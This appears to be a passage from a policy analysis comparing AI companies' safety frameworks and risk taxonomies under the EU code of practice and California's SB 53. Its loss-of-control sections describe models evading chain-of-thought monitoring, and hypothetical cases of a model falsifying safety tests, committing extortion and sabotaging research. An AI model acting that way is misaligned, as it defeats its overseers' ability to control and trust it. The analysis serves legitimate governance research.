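| Size of harm | Death or grave injury to thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Much lower |

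In the cyber row, the new framework's Tier 2 describes substantial help to "small organizations", while the old framework's High threshold doesn't specify an attacker. Otherwise the levels are similar enough that a model at High would normally reach Tier 2, and a model at Critical would reach Tier 3.

In September, OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. If OpenAI judges Astra the same way under the governance framework, the model is already at the top tier. The European code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would need to define a fourth tier.

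OpenAI's new document adopts SB 53's bar for economic damage, which is more than a hundred times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework. But the lower figures for harm have less effect than they seem to, because the upper tiers for weapons and cyberattacks still follow thresholds that OpenAI wrote with far larger disasters in mind. A model might help cause a billion-dollar incident without reaching Tier 2. OpenAI could still consider that possibility when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the model's tier would not reflect it.

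OpenAI also changed California's wording from deaths and serious injuries to "50 fatalities". An accident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the law's figure but not OpenAI's. This may not matter in practice, because OpenAI's definition also covers "severe harm" in general and gives the figures as an example.

#### Loss of control

OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines the two laws. It takes the inability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model from the European code and the list of crimes from California's law. The resulting category is broader than any in the Preparedness Framework. It includes models that escape oversight, improve themselves, or commit extortion without human direction.

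The tiers combine a model's skill at work with its skill at deception. At Tier 2, a model matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks. It can also reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI doesn't say whether a model must do both to reach the tier. If it must, a highly capable research model that can't reliably evade detection could pass the older High threshold for self-improvement and remain below Tier 2.

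The new tiers also omit the measure of speed in the Critical threshold for self-improvement. Tier 3 requires a model to outperform the most expert humans on most complex projects and to be stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out evasion. Both thresholds describe very powerful systems, but a company would need different evidence to check whether a model meets each one.

OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. The exception makes sense, because self-improvement was the only part of this category that already had thresholds. The exploratory tiers are more specific than a heading alone, but they are weaker evidence of a settled policy than the tiers for cyberattacks.

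#### Manipulation and monitoring

OpenAI also calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, and it describes no tiers for this category. It writes that many of these risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring", rather than through evaluations of the model before release. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but is still in the early stages of developing an approach for this one.

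There is a good case for monitoring how customers use a model. An influence campaign depends on fake accounts, an audience and the political moment, which a test of the model alone reproduces poorly. Investigators who monitor use can notice dozens of accounts producing the same message and respond to tactics that nobody thought to include in a test.

But monitoring begins after release, so it may detect a campaign only after people have been harmed. It also gives a company little help in deciding whether to release a model. Google DeepMind's trials with human participants suggest that a company can learn something about persuasion before release, even if the results don't fully apply to an election. The European code requires both evaluations and monitoring for every systemic risk a company identifies.

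#### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI includes nuclear and radiological weapons in its CBRN category but builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It says it has not fully studied the nuclear risk partly because much of the necessary expertise is classified and the law restricts access to information and equipment. It adds that an attacker would also need fissile material, specialised machinery and knowledge of ballistics. OpenAI plans to keep developing threat models and to consult national security officials about how to assess the risk.

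These reasons explain why a public test can't settle whether a model would help someone build a nuclear bomb, but they don't rule out partial tests. The European code's examples of evaluation methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which are tests that use safer stand-ins for secret information. The reasons also apply less well to radiological weapons. A device that scatters radioactive material doesn't need a nuclear explosion, so fissile material and ballistics don't pose the same obstacles. A crosswalk should therefore give nuclear and radiological weapons separate rows, even though OpenAI discusses them together.

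### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes it as the first such plan from a major AI company. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would use the document to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

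| Subject | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Covered, with the same two definitions as of June 2026 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Covered |
| Cyber offence | No threshold | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Covered, with at least two tiers |
| Sabotage and loss of control | Threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Covered |
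| Automated research | Threshold | Not a separate item in the announcement |

Anthropic's legally required document includes three categories missing from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy: cyber offence, manipulation, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Anyone who read only the policy would conclude that Anthropic has no formal category for cyberattacks, although they are one of the most heavily tested subjects in its system cards.

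Anthropic says in a footnote to its voluntary policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions, such as SB 53's, in separate documents. An accident that killed 60 people could therefore be catastrophic under the compliance framework but fall far short of the "existential threats" that the voluntary policy gives as an example.

For chemical and biological weapons, the separation has little effect on testing. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 uses the same pair of definitions for both frameworks (Anthropic, 2026), so one set of evaluations can inform both. A comparison that counted those evaluations once under each framework would overstate the amount of testing.

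Automated research is the main subject that gets more prominence in Anthropic's voluntary policy than in the lists that laws require. The European code mentions it as a possible cause of loss of control, and SB 53 doesn't name it. Anthropic would like lawmakers to give it more weight. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's proposal for regulation names four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research. The proposal's list doesn't include manipulation. Anthropic's voluntary list, its compliance list and the list it recommends to governments therefore all differ.

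### Whether law changes the tests

The European code requires much more testing than California's SB 53 does. For each systemic risk, a signatory must run evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it sets and assesses its thresholds, follow its own framework, and publish a summary of its assessments with each new model, but the developer largely chooses the tests. The California State Assembly noted in its analysis of the earlier version of the bill that the bill set no particular standards for companies' plans and only required companies to explain them.

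Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 produces a "disclosure of intent" when verified compliance is needed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

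Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, take a more favourable view. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose what supports them, and public bodies check the claims. They also acknowledge that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, so they disagree with the critics more about whether the law is a good start than about the present state of verification. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that reports a test it never ran takes a legal risk as well as a reputational one.

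Manipulation shows most clearly what the European list has changed in practice. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now list it in their legal documents, but neither has a threshold for it in its voluntary policy. Anthropic has tiers and has published an evaluation, though the result was inconclusive. OpenAI's published framework has no tiers and favours monitoring. The legal category has therefore led Anthropic to test for manipulation, while OpenAI has so far mainly listed it.

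OpenAI's position appears to conflict with the code, which requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks. But it may not be a breach, because the code allows companies to publish a summary and give the full framework only to the AI Office. OpenAI describes its public document as such a summary, so the missing tiers could be in the full framework.

Anthropic's evaluation doesn't prove that the law caused more testing either. The company had its own reasons to study influence operations, and it says that much of the compliance framework reflects practices it has followed for years. It also links that framework to its use of outside testers, who receive different versions of a model, including some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Their findings inform decisions about release. Comparing system cards from before and after the law would show whether the company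 expanded such testing or only began describing it as legal compliance.

### The risk of a shared blind spot

A list that every company has to use could lead them all to overlook the same danger. A company that must define tiers for four risks has less staff time and money for a fifth. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a response to the first draft of the European code, warned that work on the listed categories could divert resources from risks better supported by recent evidence. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* raised a related concern about the second draft, which required companies only to consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for additional systemic risks. The final code keeps the basic division between four compulsory risks and a search for others.

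The search may also filter out serious harms. For example, the code lists sexual images of real people made without their consent as a risk for companies to consider. Older and smaller models can produce these images too, so a company might reasonably decide that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models and drop it from the list. Other laws would then have to protect the victims.

The lists in these laws are also not wholly independent of company policies. GovAI notes that companies' frameworks served as a foundation for regulation, including in California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. If companies missed a danger in 2023, the laws could omit it too, and companies would then be following an official list with the same gap. Templates may add to the similarity, since METR (2025)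 has published a model framework for companies to adapt to the European code.

On the other hand, companies were copying from one another before any law required a list, and their legal lists include dangers that their voluntary policies have dropped. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, then included manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators a year later. Anthropic's compliance framework of December 2025 covers nuclear and radiological threats, which its voluntary policy dropped two months later. The voluntary policies also remain in force, so companies can still act on dangers that lawmakers have overlooked, as Anthropic does with automated research. A common minimum also makes omissions easier to see, because a missing category no longer looks like a company's preference.

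How well this comparison works over time depends on whether anyone updates the lists. The experts who led drafting of the European safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years. They also worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and proposed a dedicated unit. In California, the Department of Technology must reconsider several definitions of which models and developers the law covers every year from 2027, but this requirement doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk.

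The European code's search for additional risks is the best safeguard against every company missing the same risk, if companies take the search seriously. OpenAI's public framework names the four specified risks and no others. OpenAI may have examined many other candidates and found none that qualified, or it may have barely looked beyond the compulsory list. Publishing the rejected candidates, with a sentence on why each one failed, would let outsiders tell which is true.

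## Choosing a common list of risks to compare against

Comparing every pair among *n* frameworks takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, or 66 for the twelve companies METR counted in 2025. If an analyst instead maps each framework onto one common list of risks, called a reference list, twelve mappings are enough. When one company revises its policy, the analyst then has to check one mapping instead of eleven tables.

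NIST's collection of crosswalks largely works this way. Singapore's testing framework and South Korea's guidebook for trustworthy AI each have a table linking them to NIST's framework, so a reader can use the tables to compare the two. This comparison is weaker than a direct one because two categories can each overlap with the same NIST item without overlapping with each other.

A reference list also hides any distinction it doesn't make. One widely used list has a single entry for "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". If one company has a threshold only for hacking and another only for biological weapons, both go under that entry, and the table shows a match.

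### The MIT AI Risk Repository

That entry comes from the AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built it from published classifications of AI risk. Their searches found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that predicts which records are worth reading, and kept 43 documents. Experts later suggested others, bringing the total to 74, and the team extracted 1,725 risks from them.

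The full list has 1,725 rows, which is too long for most people to use as a reference. The Domain Taxonomy is more useful for a comparison because it sorts the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The team tried to sort the extracted risks into an existing taxonomy of language-model risks, and changed the categories until the risks fitted. The original taxonomy had no good place for failures of AI system safety, attacks on AI systems or competition between developers, so the team added categories for them.

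The list's strength is its breadth. None of the 74 documents covers all 24 subdomains, and they cover eight on average. The list includes subjects that most of the documents omit, such as the welfare of AI systems (covered in 3 per cent of them) and risks from many AI agents interacting (7 per cent).

It is much coarser on the dangers that company frameworks focus on. It divides discrimination and toxic content into three subdomains but puts cyberattacks and every kind of weapon into one. The database also doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is. A single reviewer coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

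Version 4 came out in December 2025. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, from August 2024, had about 770 risks, so any count needs to be cited with its version. Subdomains are safer to cite by name than by number. In the paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the project's main web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses the two numbers.

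### AIR 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* takes its categories from policies instead of research. The researchers read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies, line by line. They worked by hand, without language models, to avoid invented entries. Their list has four levels, with 4 categories at the top, then 16, then 45, and 314 at the bottom. The bottom categories are very specific, such as unqualified advice on accounting.

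This makes AIR 2024 a good list for comparing usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model, but a poor one for comparing safety frameworks. It deliberately leaves out responsible scaling and preparedness policies to focus on risks that companies legally prohibit, which are easiest to compare with binding government rules. Terms of service apply to customers, so they can prohibit writing malware but not a model's escape from oversight.

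The researchers also warn against treating high coverage as a virtue. DeepSeek's policies covered the most categories, but some of those categories, such as "subverting state power", reflect Chinese censorship. The list also predates the European code of practice.

### NIST, MLCommons and IBM

NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024 as AI 600-1, applies the agency's general risk framework to generative AI. It lists twelve risks, including help with CBRN weapons, harmful bias, breaches of data privacy, and "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination. The list is short enough to use in an afternoon and comes with suggested actions for organisations, but it has no entry for loss of control.

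MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, designed its AILuminate hazards to sort test prompts. Version 1.0 has twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and defamation. Each hazard describes a kind of answer a chatbot shouldn't give, so the hazards are easy to match to tests. The list leaves out dangers that don't appear in a single conversation, such as a model sabotaging the research it is helping with.

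IBM's AI Risk Atlas began as a white paper from the company's AI ethics board. According to *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), the atlas draws on earlier research, real incidents and expert advice, and groups risks by where they originate. In March 2025 there were four groups: input, inference, output and non-technical. IBM has since added a fifth for AI agents.

The atlas comes with the best tools. Its open-source collection, Risk Atlas Nexus, stores several risk lists, including MIT's, NIST's and AIR 2024, and the links between them. Users can add their own lists and links. An analyst who maps a company's framework to one stored list can follow the links to another, although errors may build up with each link.

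*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which describes a rival list for auditors, notes that IBM's grouping by origin suits development teams but complicates comparisons with the law, because regulators sort by type of harm. For example, private information can leak because it was in the training data or because a user typed it into a prompt. A regulator might treat both leaks as the same privacy problem, while the atlas lists them under separate origins.

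Slattery and colleagues included all four of these other lists among their 74 documents, so their coding gives a rough comparison.

| List | Size | What an entry describes | MIT subdomains covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 24 subdomains in 7 domains | A hazard or harm | All 24, by design |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Five groups, divided into individual risks | A problem and where it originates | 16 |
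| AIR 2024 | 314 categories on the finest of four levels | Something a policy restricts | 11 |
| NIST generative AI profile | 12 risks | A risk that generative AI creates or worsens | 10 |
| AILuminate 1.0 | 12 hazards | A kind of harmful answer | 6 |

IBM's list looks like the best alternative to MIT's, but its 16 subdomains don't include the three that most company thresholds fall into: cyberattacks and weapons, AI systems pursuing their own goals, and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The lists from NIST, MLCommons and AIR 2024 cover cyberattacks and weapons but lack the other two.

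These scores probably understate coverage somewhat, because the coders assigned each risk only to its most relevant subdomain. IBM's score also dates from 2025, and the company's newer group of risks for agents may fill part of the gap. Still, mapping Google DeepMind's or Anthropic's framework onto any one of these four lists will probably leave some thresholds without a match.

### How the choice of list changes the score

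Google DeepMind's framework 3.1 covers all four risks in the European code: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its coverage of loss of control depends on its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

Against MIT's 24 subdomains, the same framework covers four, or 17 per cent. This count follows MIT's rule of one subdomain per risk:

- Harmful manipulation goes under disinformation and influence at scale.
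- CBRN and cyber both go under cyberattacks and weapons.
- Stealth and situational awareness goes under AI pursuing its own goals.
- The two machine learning research levels go under dangerous capabilities, whose definition mentions AI development.

The framework is the same, but the longer list includes 20 more subjects, including environmental harm and the quality of employment, which Google DeepMind never meant the framework to address.

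The list can also change how two companies compare. The table below adds Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, with its chemical and biological thresholds counted as covering CBRN.

| Reference list | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Anthropic 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| European code's specified risks | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| MIT domains | 2 of 7 (29%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| MIT subdomains | 4 of 24 (17%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |

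Google DeepMind's framework looks twice as broad as Anthropic's on the first list, equally broad on the second and slightly broader on the third. Anthropic's policy lacks thresholds for cyberattacks and manipulation, and the four-item list shows both omissions. The MIT subdomains show only the missing manipulation threshold, because they group cyberattacks with weapons, and Anthropic's biological thresholds are enough to count that subdomain as covered.

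Splitting that one subdomain brings it back. Suppose an analyst replaces the subdomain with five rows: cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, and other weapons. Google DeepMind now covers seven of the list's 28 rows, or 25 per cent, and Anthropic covers four, or 14 per cent. The split raises Google DeepMind's score by half and barely changes Anthropic's.

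Borderline cases also matter when the counts are this small. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions upsetting the balance of power, which is close to MIT's subdomain on the centralisation of power. Counting it there would give Anthropic four subdomains, the same as Google DeepMind, and three domains to Google DeepMind's two.

Readers can therefore learn little from a percentage of "risks covered" unless they can see the list and the coding behind it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) similarly acknowledges that its category boundaries affected how often each category of safety measure appeared in its counts. The choice of company document matters too. AIR 2024 found that Anthropic's usage policy covered more than 70 per cent of its 45 mid-level risk categories. This is consistent with the 13 per cent above, since a usage policy and a safety framework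 serve different purposes.

### Causes, capabilities and harms in one list

Long lists often put causes, capabilities and harms side by side as separate risks, even though a single risk can involve more than one of them. MIT's "Competitive dynamics" describes a cause, in which developers race each other and release unsafe systems. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers what a model can do, and "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" covers what people do with it and the resulting damage.

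A single incident can involve all three subdomains. Suppose a company cuts its testing short to beat a rival, and a gang then uses the new model's hacking ability to shut down a hospital network. An analyst could reasonably file this under any of them, but filing it under all three would count one danger three times.

MIT's rule of one subdomain per risk prevents the double counting, but it makes the classification depend heavily on wording. The dangerous capabilities subdomain and the cyberattacks and weapons subdomain both include weapons development and hacking in their definitions. Yet the coders attributed 90 per cent of the risks in the first to AI systems, and 76 per cent of those in the second to people. "A model can design a pathogen" would probably go in the first and "terrorists use a model to design a pathogen" in the second, although both may describe the same threat model.

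This is a particular problem when comparing companies, because they word their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe what a model can do, while Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes. Two companies worried about the same attack could end up in different rows because they describe it differently.

Links between lists can mix levels too. IBM's page on hallucination lists NIST's "confabulation" and "overreliance" from OWASP, a software security organisation, as related risks. Confabulation is another name for the same fault in a model, but overreliance is something users do, and it can happen with a model that rarely makes mistakes. An analyst who treated both as equivalent to hallucination would count tests of a model's accuracy as tests of how much people trust it.

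In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, try to prevent such overlaps. They distilled the lists from MIT, NIST and IBM into 15 risk types and about 50 scenarios, and wanted the scenarios to cover everything without overlapping. They found that academic lists often omit business concerns such as dependence on outside suppliers, while industry lists include little about harm to society. Combining the sources helps fill those gaps. But the 15 types still include both "Malicious Use", which describes how harm comes about, and "Societal Impact", which describes what it affects, and an influence campaign could plausibly go under either.

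It is more dependable to use one level for the rows and put the others in columns. If the rows are harms, one column can show who acts and another can show the capability involved. The MIT repository's second classification, the Causal Taxonomy, supplies some of these columns. It records whether a person or an AI system causes a risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

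For manipulation, the first column would list "human" for Google DeepMind's threshold and "AI" for Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems. Both can share a row for damage to people's beliefs and still be told apart. The timing column needs a note, because Slattery and colleagues take deployment to mean use by end users. A model that sabotages research inside the company before release would therefore count as a pre-deployment risk, even if hundreds of employees were already using it.

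### Which list to use

The right list depends on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. For a regulator asking whether companies treat the same dangers as emergencies, the European code's four risks are a good start. The regulator should split CBRN into its parts and add a row for automated research, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover.

The MIT list is better for finding subjects that a company has overlooked altogether, and it suits system cards. Of the five lists, for example, only MIT's has a place for the section on model welfare in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that MIT's researchers have also mapped more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents to a set of taxonomies that includes AI risks. This mapping makes it easier to add the law to the comparison.

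AIR 2024 suits a comparison of what companies forbid their customers to do, and it has a matching set of test prompts, *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024). AILuminate suits the narrower question of how safely chatbots answer dangerous requests. A hospital or bank choosing a model for its staff would get more from NIST's or IBM's list, because it will probably care more about privacy and accuracy than about whether the model can automate AI research.

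Whichever list is used, the table needs an extra row for thresholds that fit none of the list's categories. Without that row, an analyst will be tempted to force them into the nearest category, and the comparison will hide dangers that the list's makers didn't think of. If many thresholds end up in the extra row, the list is unsuitable for the comparison.

The analyst should repeat the comparison with a second list, preferably one built from different sources. AIR 2024 and the MIT list, for example, are only partly independent, because AIR 2024 is one of MIT's 74 sources. An omission that shows up on both lists is worth investigating first. If it shows up on only one, as Anthropic's missing cyber threshold does, the definitions usually explain why. Risks from interacting AI agents have their own row only on the MIT list, so a comparison using only the European list of four would probably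 miss them.

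## Deciding whether two categories mean the same thing

Even with a reference list to sort categories into, someone has to decide which ones belong together. A yes or no is rarely enough. For example, OpenAI's "loss of control" and Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems cover some of the same dangers but differ on others.

### Five relations

In 2024, NIST published a method for comparing standards and regulations using ideas from set theory. Each category stands for the set of cases that fall under it, so two categories can relate in five ways.

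| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Every case under one falls under the other | Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds in its two frameworks, as of June 2026 |
| Narrower | Every case under A falls under B, which also has others | Biological weapons and CBRN weapons |
| Broader | Every case under B falls under A, which also has others | CBRN weapons and biological weapons |
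| Overlapping | They share some cases, and each has others | Attacks on power grids (some are physical) and cyberattacks |
| Unrelated | They share no cases | Chemical weapons and automated AI research |

NIST also has the analyst state whether a judgement is based on the wording of the two items, their meaning, or what happens when an organisation carries them out. Wording is the weakest basis for comparing safety frameworks, because companies choose their own headings.

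Libraries and archives use a web standard called the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS) to link their subject headings. Its relations are exact, close, broad, narrow and related matches. "A broad match B" means that B is the broader category, which is easy to get backwards. A close match means two terms are near enough to swap for some purposes, and a related match means some other association, such as cause and effect. Neither quite means partial overlap. SKOS also has no relation for "unrelated", so a missing link could mean either that someone compared two categories and found nothing in common or that nobody compared them.

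The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM), which grew out of work on biomedical data, lets an analyst record an explicit "not" when two categories don't match. This distinguishes a rejected match from a missing link, which may only mean that nobody compared the two. Each row of an SSSOM table holds one mapping and must include a justification, such as that a computer matched similar names or a person compared the definitions. A row can also record who made the mapping and how confident they were.

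The relation determines what an analyst can infer from a chain of links. If A is narrower than B, and B is narrower than C, then A is narrower than C. But if A and C are both narrower than B, they may have nothing in common, as with the hacking and bioweapons thresholds, which both fall under a single MIT entry.

### A five-part test

To decide how two categories relate, an analyst can compare who acts, what the model can do, what harm follows, how severe the harm is, and the threshold (how capable the model must be before the company responds). Two categories mean the same thing only if all five match.

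The other relations follow from the same comparison. Suppose a category covers every combination of the actors, capabilities, harms, severities and levels of ability that its definition allows. Then:

- A is narrower than B if no field of A is wider than the same field of B, and at least one is narrower.
- A and B overlap if they have something in common on every field, but each allows cases that the other excludes.
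- A and B are unrelated if even one field has nothing in common.

Suppose company A covers cyberattacks by anyone that kill more than 1,000 people, and company B covers cyberattacks by criminals that kill more than 50. A's category is broader on the actor but narrower on severity, so the two categories overlap. An attack by a foreign army that kills 5,000 people falls only under A, and a criminal attack that kills 60 falls only under B.

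Some thresholds contain an "or", and each alternative needs its own comparison. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's top tier for weapons either by helping an expert develop a new threat or by completing the whole production cycle itself with laboratory equipment. The expert is the actor in the first case and the model is the actor in the second, so a single comparison would hide that difference.

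A field marked "not stated", such as the attacker in Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, is harder to compare. The threshold might cover every attacker, or the company might just not have specified one. An analyst can't call that field equal to another company's, so it's better to record the relation that the remaining fields support and mark it as provisional.

Few pairs of categories from different companies will pass this test, so most entries in the table will be "overlapping", which may not seem very informative. The test is strict because people who see "equal" assume that a result for one category also holds for the other, and a difference in any of the five fields can make that false. An "overlapping" entry is still useful if it names the field that differs, as in "overlapping: same weapons, different attackers".

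### Jingle and jangle

This test guards against two mistakes that psychologists call the jingle and jangle fallacies. The jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. The jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley added in 1927, is the assumption that two things differ because they have different names. For example, Kelley thought that tests of intelligence and tests of school achievement measured largely the same thing.

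In a crosswalk, a jingle error creates a false match, which can hide a gap. For example, xAI and OpenAI both use the heading "loss of control", but xAI's limit is a rate of dishonest answers on a benchmark, while OpenAI's tiers describe autonomy and stealth. A jangle error creates a false gap, as when someone mistakes Anthropic's renamed sabotage threshold for a new one.

Searching by keyword can lead to both errors. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined how 200 of the world's largest companies discuss AI risks in public documents. They used search terms to find relevant passages, and "deepfake" appears in their lists for three risks: toxic content, pollution of the information ecosystem, and fraud. A reader can't tell from the word alone which risk a company means. The researchers therefore had a language model classify each passage, and a person checked the result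 for every company and risk.

### Loss of control, sabotage and stealth

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a category for AI systems that act against the people in charge of them. The table compares the second of OpenAI's three tiers with the nearest level at each of the other two companies.

| Field | OpenAI: loss of control, Tier 2 | Anthropic: misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness |
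|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The model | The AI system, possibly because someone directed it | The model |
| Capability | Expert-level work on long tasks; evading detection | Moderate autonomy and subterfuge, with heavy reliance and wide access | Understanding its deployment; getting around oversight |
| Harm | Escape from control, or autonomous violence, extortion or theft | Sabotage | Undermining of human control |
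| Severity | Severe, for example more than 50 deaths | Much higher odds of a later global catastrophe | Significant, but short of severe |
| Threshold | Reliably evades detection, even by chain-of-thought monitoring | Such sabotage is plausible | Evades basic oversight; the company cannot rule out the harm |

Three imagined incidents show how far these categories agree.

First, a model that helps an AI company run safety tests falsifies the results so that a flawed successor is released. Anthropic expects its threshold to cover this kind of danger first. The incident also fits OpenAI's definition, because the model has evaded its developer's control, and Google DeepMind's concern about undermining human control.

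In the next case, a model that manages a firm's accounts extorts $2 billion from a rival without being told to. OpenAI's category explicitly includes extortion without human direction. The incident falls outside Anthropic's threshold unless it also makes a global catastrophe more likely. It's unclear whether Google DeepMind's definition covers the incident, because the definition doesn't specify what counts as significantly undermining human control.

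A prototype might be good at slipping past basic monitoring but run in a sealed test environment with access to nothing valuable. It could reach Google DeepMind's level, which mainly describes abilities. It would not reach Anthropic's until people relied on it and gave it access to sensitive assets. To reach OpenAI's Tier 2, it would also have to be able to do expert-level work and avoid detection by people or systems that read its reasoning.

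Each pair of categories therefore overlaps, but no two are equivalent. The order is clearer on stealth alone. A model stealthy enough for OpenAI's Tier 2 would probably be stealthy enough for Google DeepMind's level, but not necessarily the reverse. Google DeepMind gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of an extra safeguard for models that reach its level, so it evidently expects this monitoring to work on some of them, whereas a model at OpenAI's Tier 2 can already evade it.

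The actor field differs less obviously. Anthropic's definition covers systems that could carry out sabotage if someone directed them to, "either deliberately or inadvertently". This appears to include a model that an employee has secretly trained to sabotage the company, even though the employee still controls it and only the company has lost control. OpenAI's category probably covers the same case, since it includes evading the controls of a model's developer. Google DeepMind's wording leaves it unclear whether its category does.

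### CBRN and chemical and biological weapons

Google DeepMind covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Anthropic's voluntary policy covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's category is therefore narrower in subject, but the two companies' thresholds overlap without either falling entirely within the other.

The two companies use different criteria to define the actors. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, while Google DeepMind's concerns actors with low to medium resources. A science graduate with a rich backer could fall under only Anthropic's threshold, and an experienced chemist with little money could fall under only Google DeepMind's.

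Anthropic's May 2026 revision of its threshold for novel weapons replaced a "moderately resourced" team with a well-resourced one. The earlier team could fit Google DeepMind's description. Google DeepMind doesn't define medium resources, but the new team probably exceeds them. If so, the two companies' thresholds no longer have an actor in common and are unrelated under the five-part test, although both still concern biological weapons. An analyst should record that shared subject in a note.

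The label "CBRN" can be misleading. OpenAI's legal framework and Google DeepMind both use it as a category heading, but the upper tiers of OpenAI's category describe only chemical and biological threats. A table of headings would show full agreement on nuclear weapons, which could lead to a jingle error, where readers assume two categories are the same because they share a name.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's CBRN Tier 2 is close to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, despite the different names. Both concern people with basic technical training, and both concern existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. They still differ in a few ways:

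- OpenAI's tier requires the model to help someone create a threat. Anthropic's threshold requires help both to make or obtain a weapon and to deploy it.
- OpenAI measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic doesn't state a baseline in its definition.
- Anthropic requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages". OpenAI's tier has no such condition.

A model that could guide a novice through making a toxin but not spreading it might therefore reach OpenAI's tier but not Anthropic's threshold. Under SKOS, the two categories would be a close match. Under the five-part test, they overlap and differ mainly in capability and severity.

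### Self-improvement and automated research

OpenAI's "AI self-improvement", Anthropic's "automated R&D in key domains" and Google DeepMind's "ML R&D" all mainly concern AI that speeds up AI research, although the names suggest three different subjects. "Self-improvement" is particularly misleading, because a model can meet OpenAI's High threshold by assisting human researchers, without changing itself.

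| Company and level | How much work the model can do | How much faster progress is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Equals a mid-career engineer assisting each researcher | No requirement |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research | Five times the 2024 pace |
| Anthropic | Replaces all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the baseline, observed or expected |
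| Google DeepMind | Automates any team that works on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | "Substantially" above historical rates |

For OpenAI's Critical level, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a model needs to meet only one of the two columns. Google DeepMind gives each column its own level, while OpenAI and Anthropic put both under one threshold.

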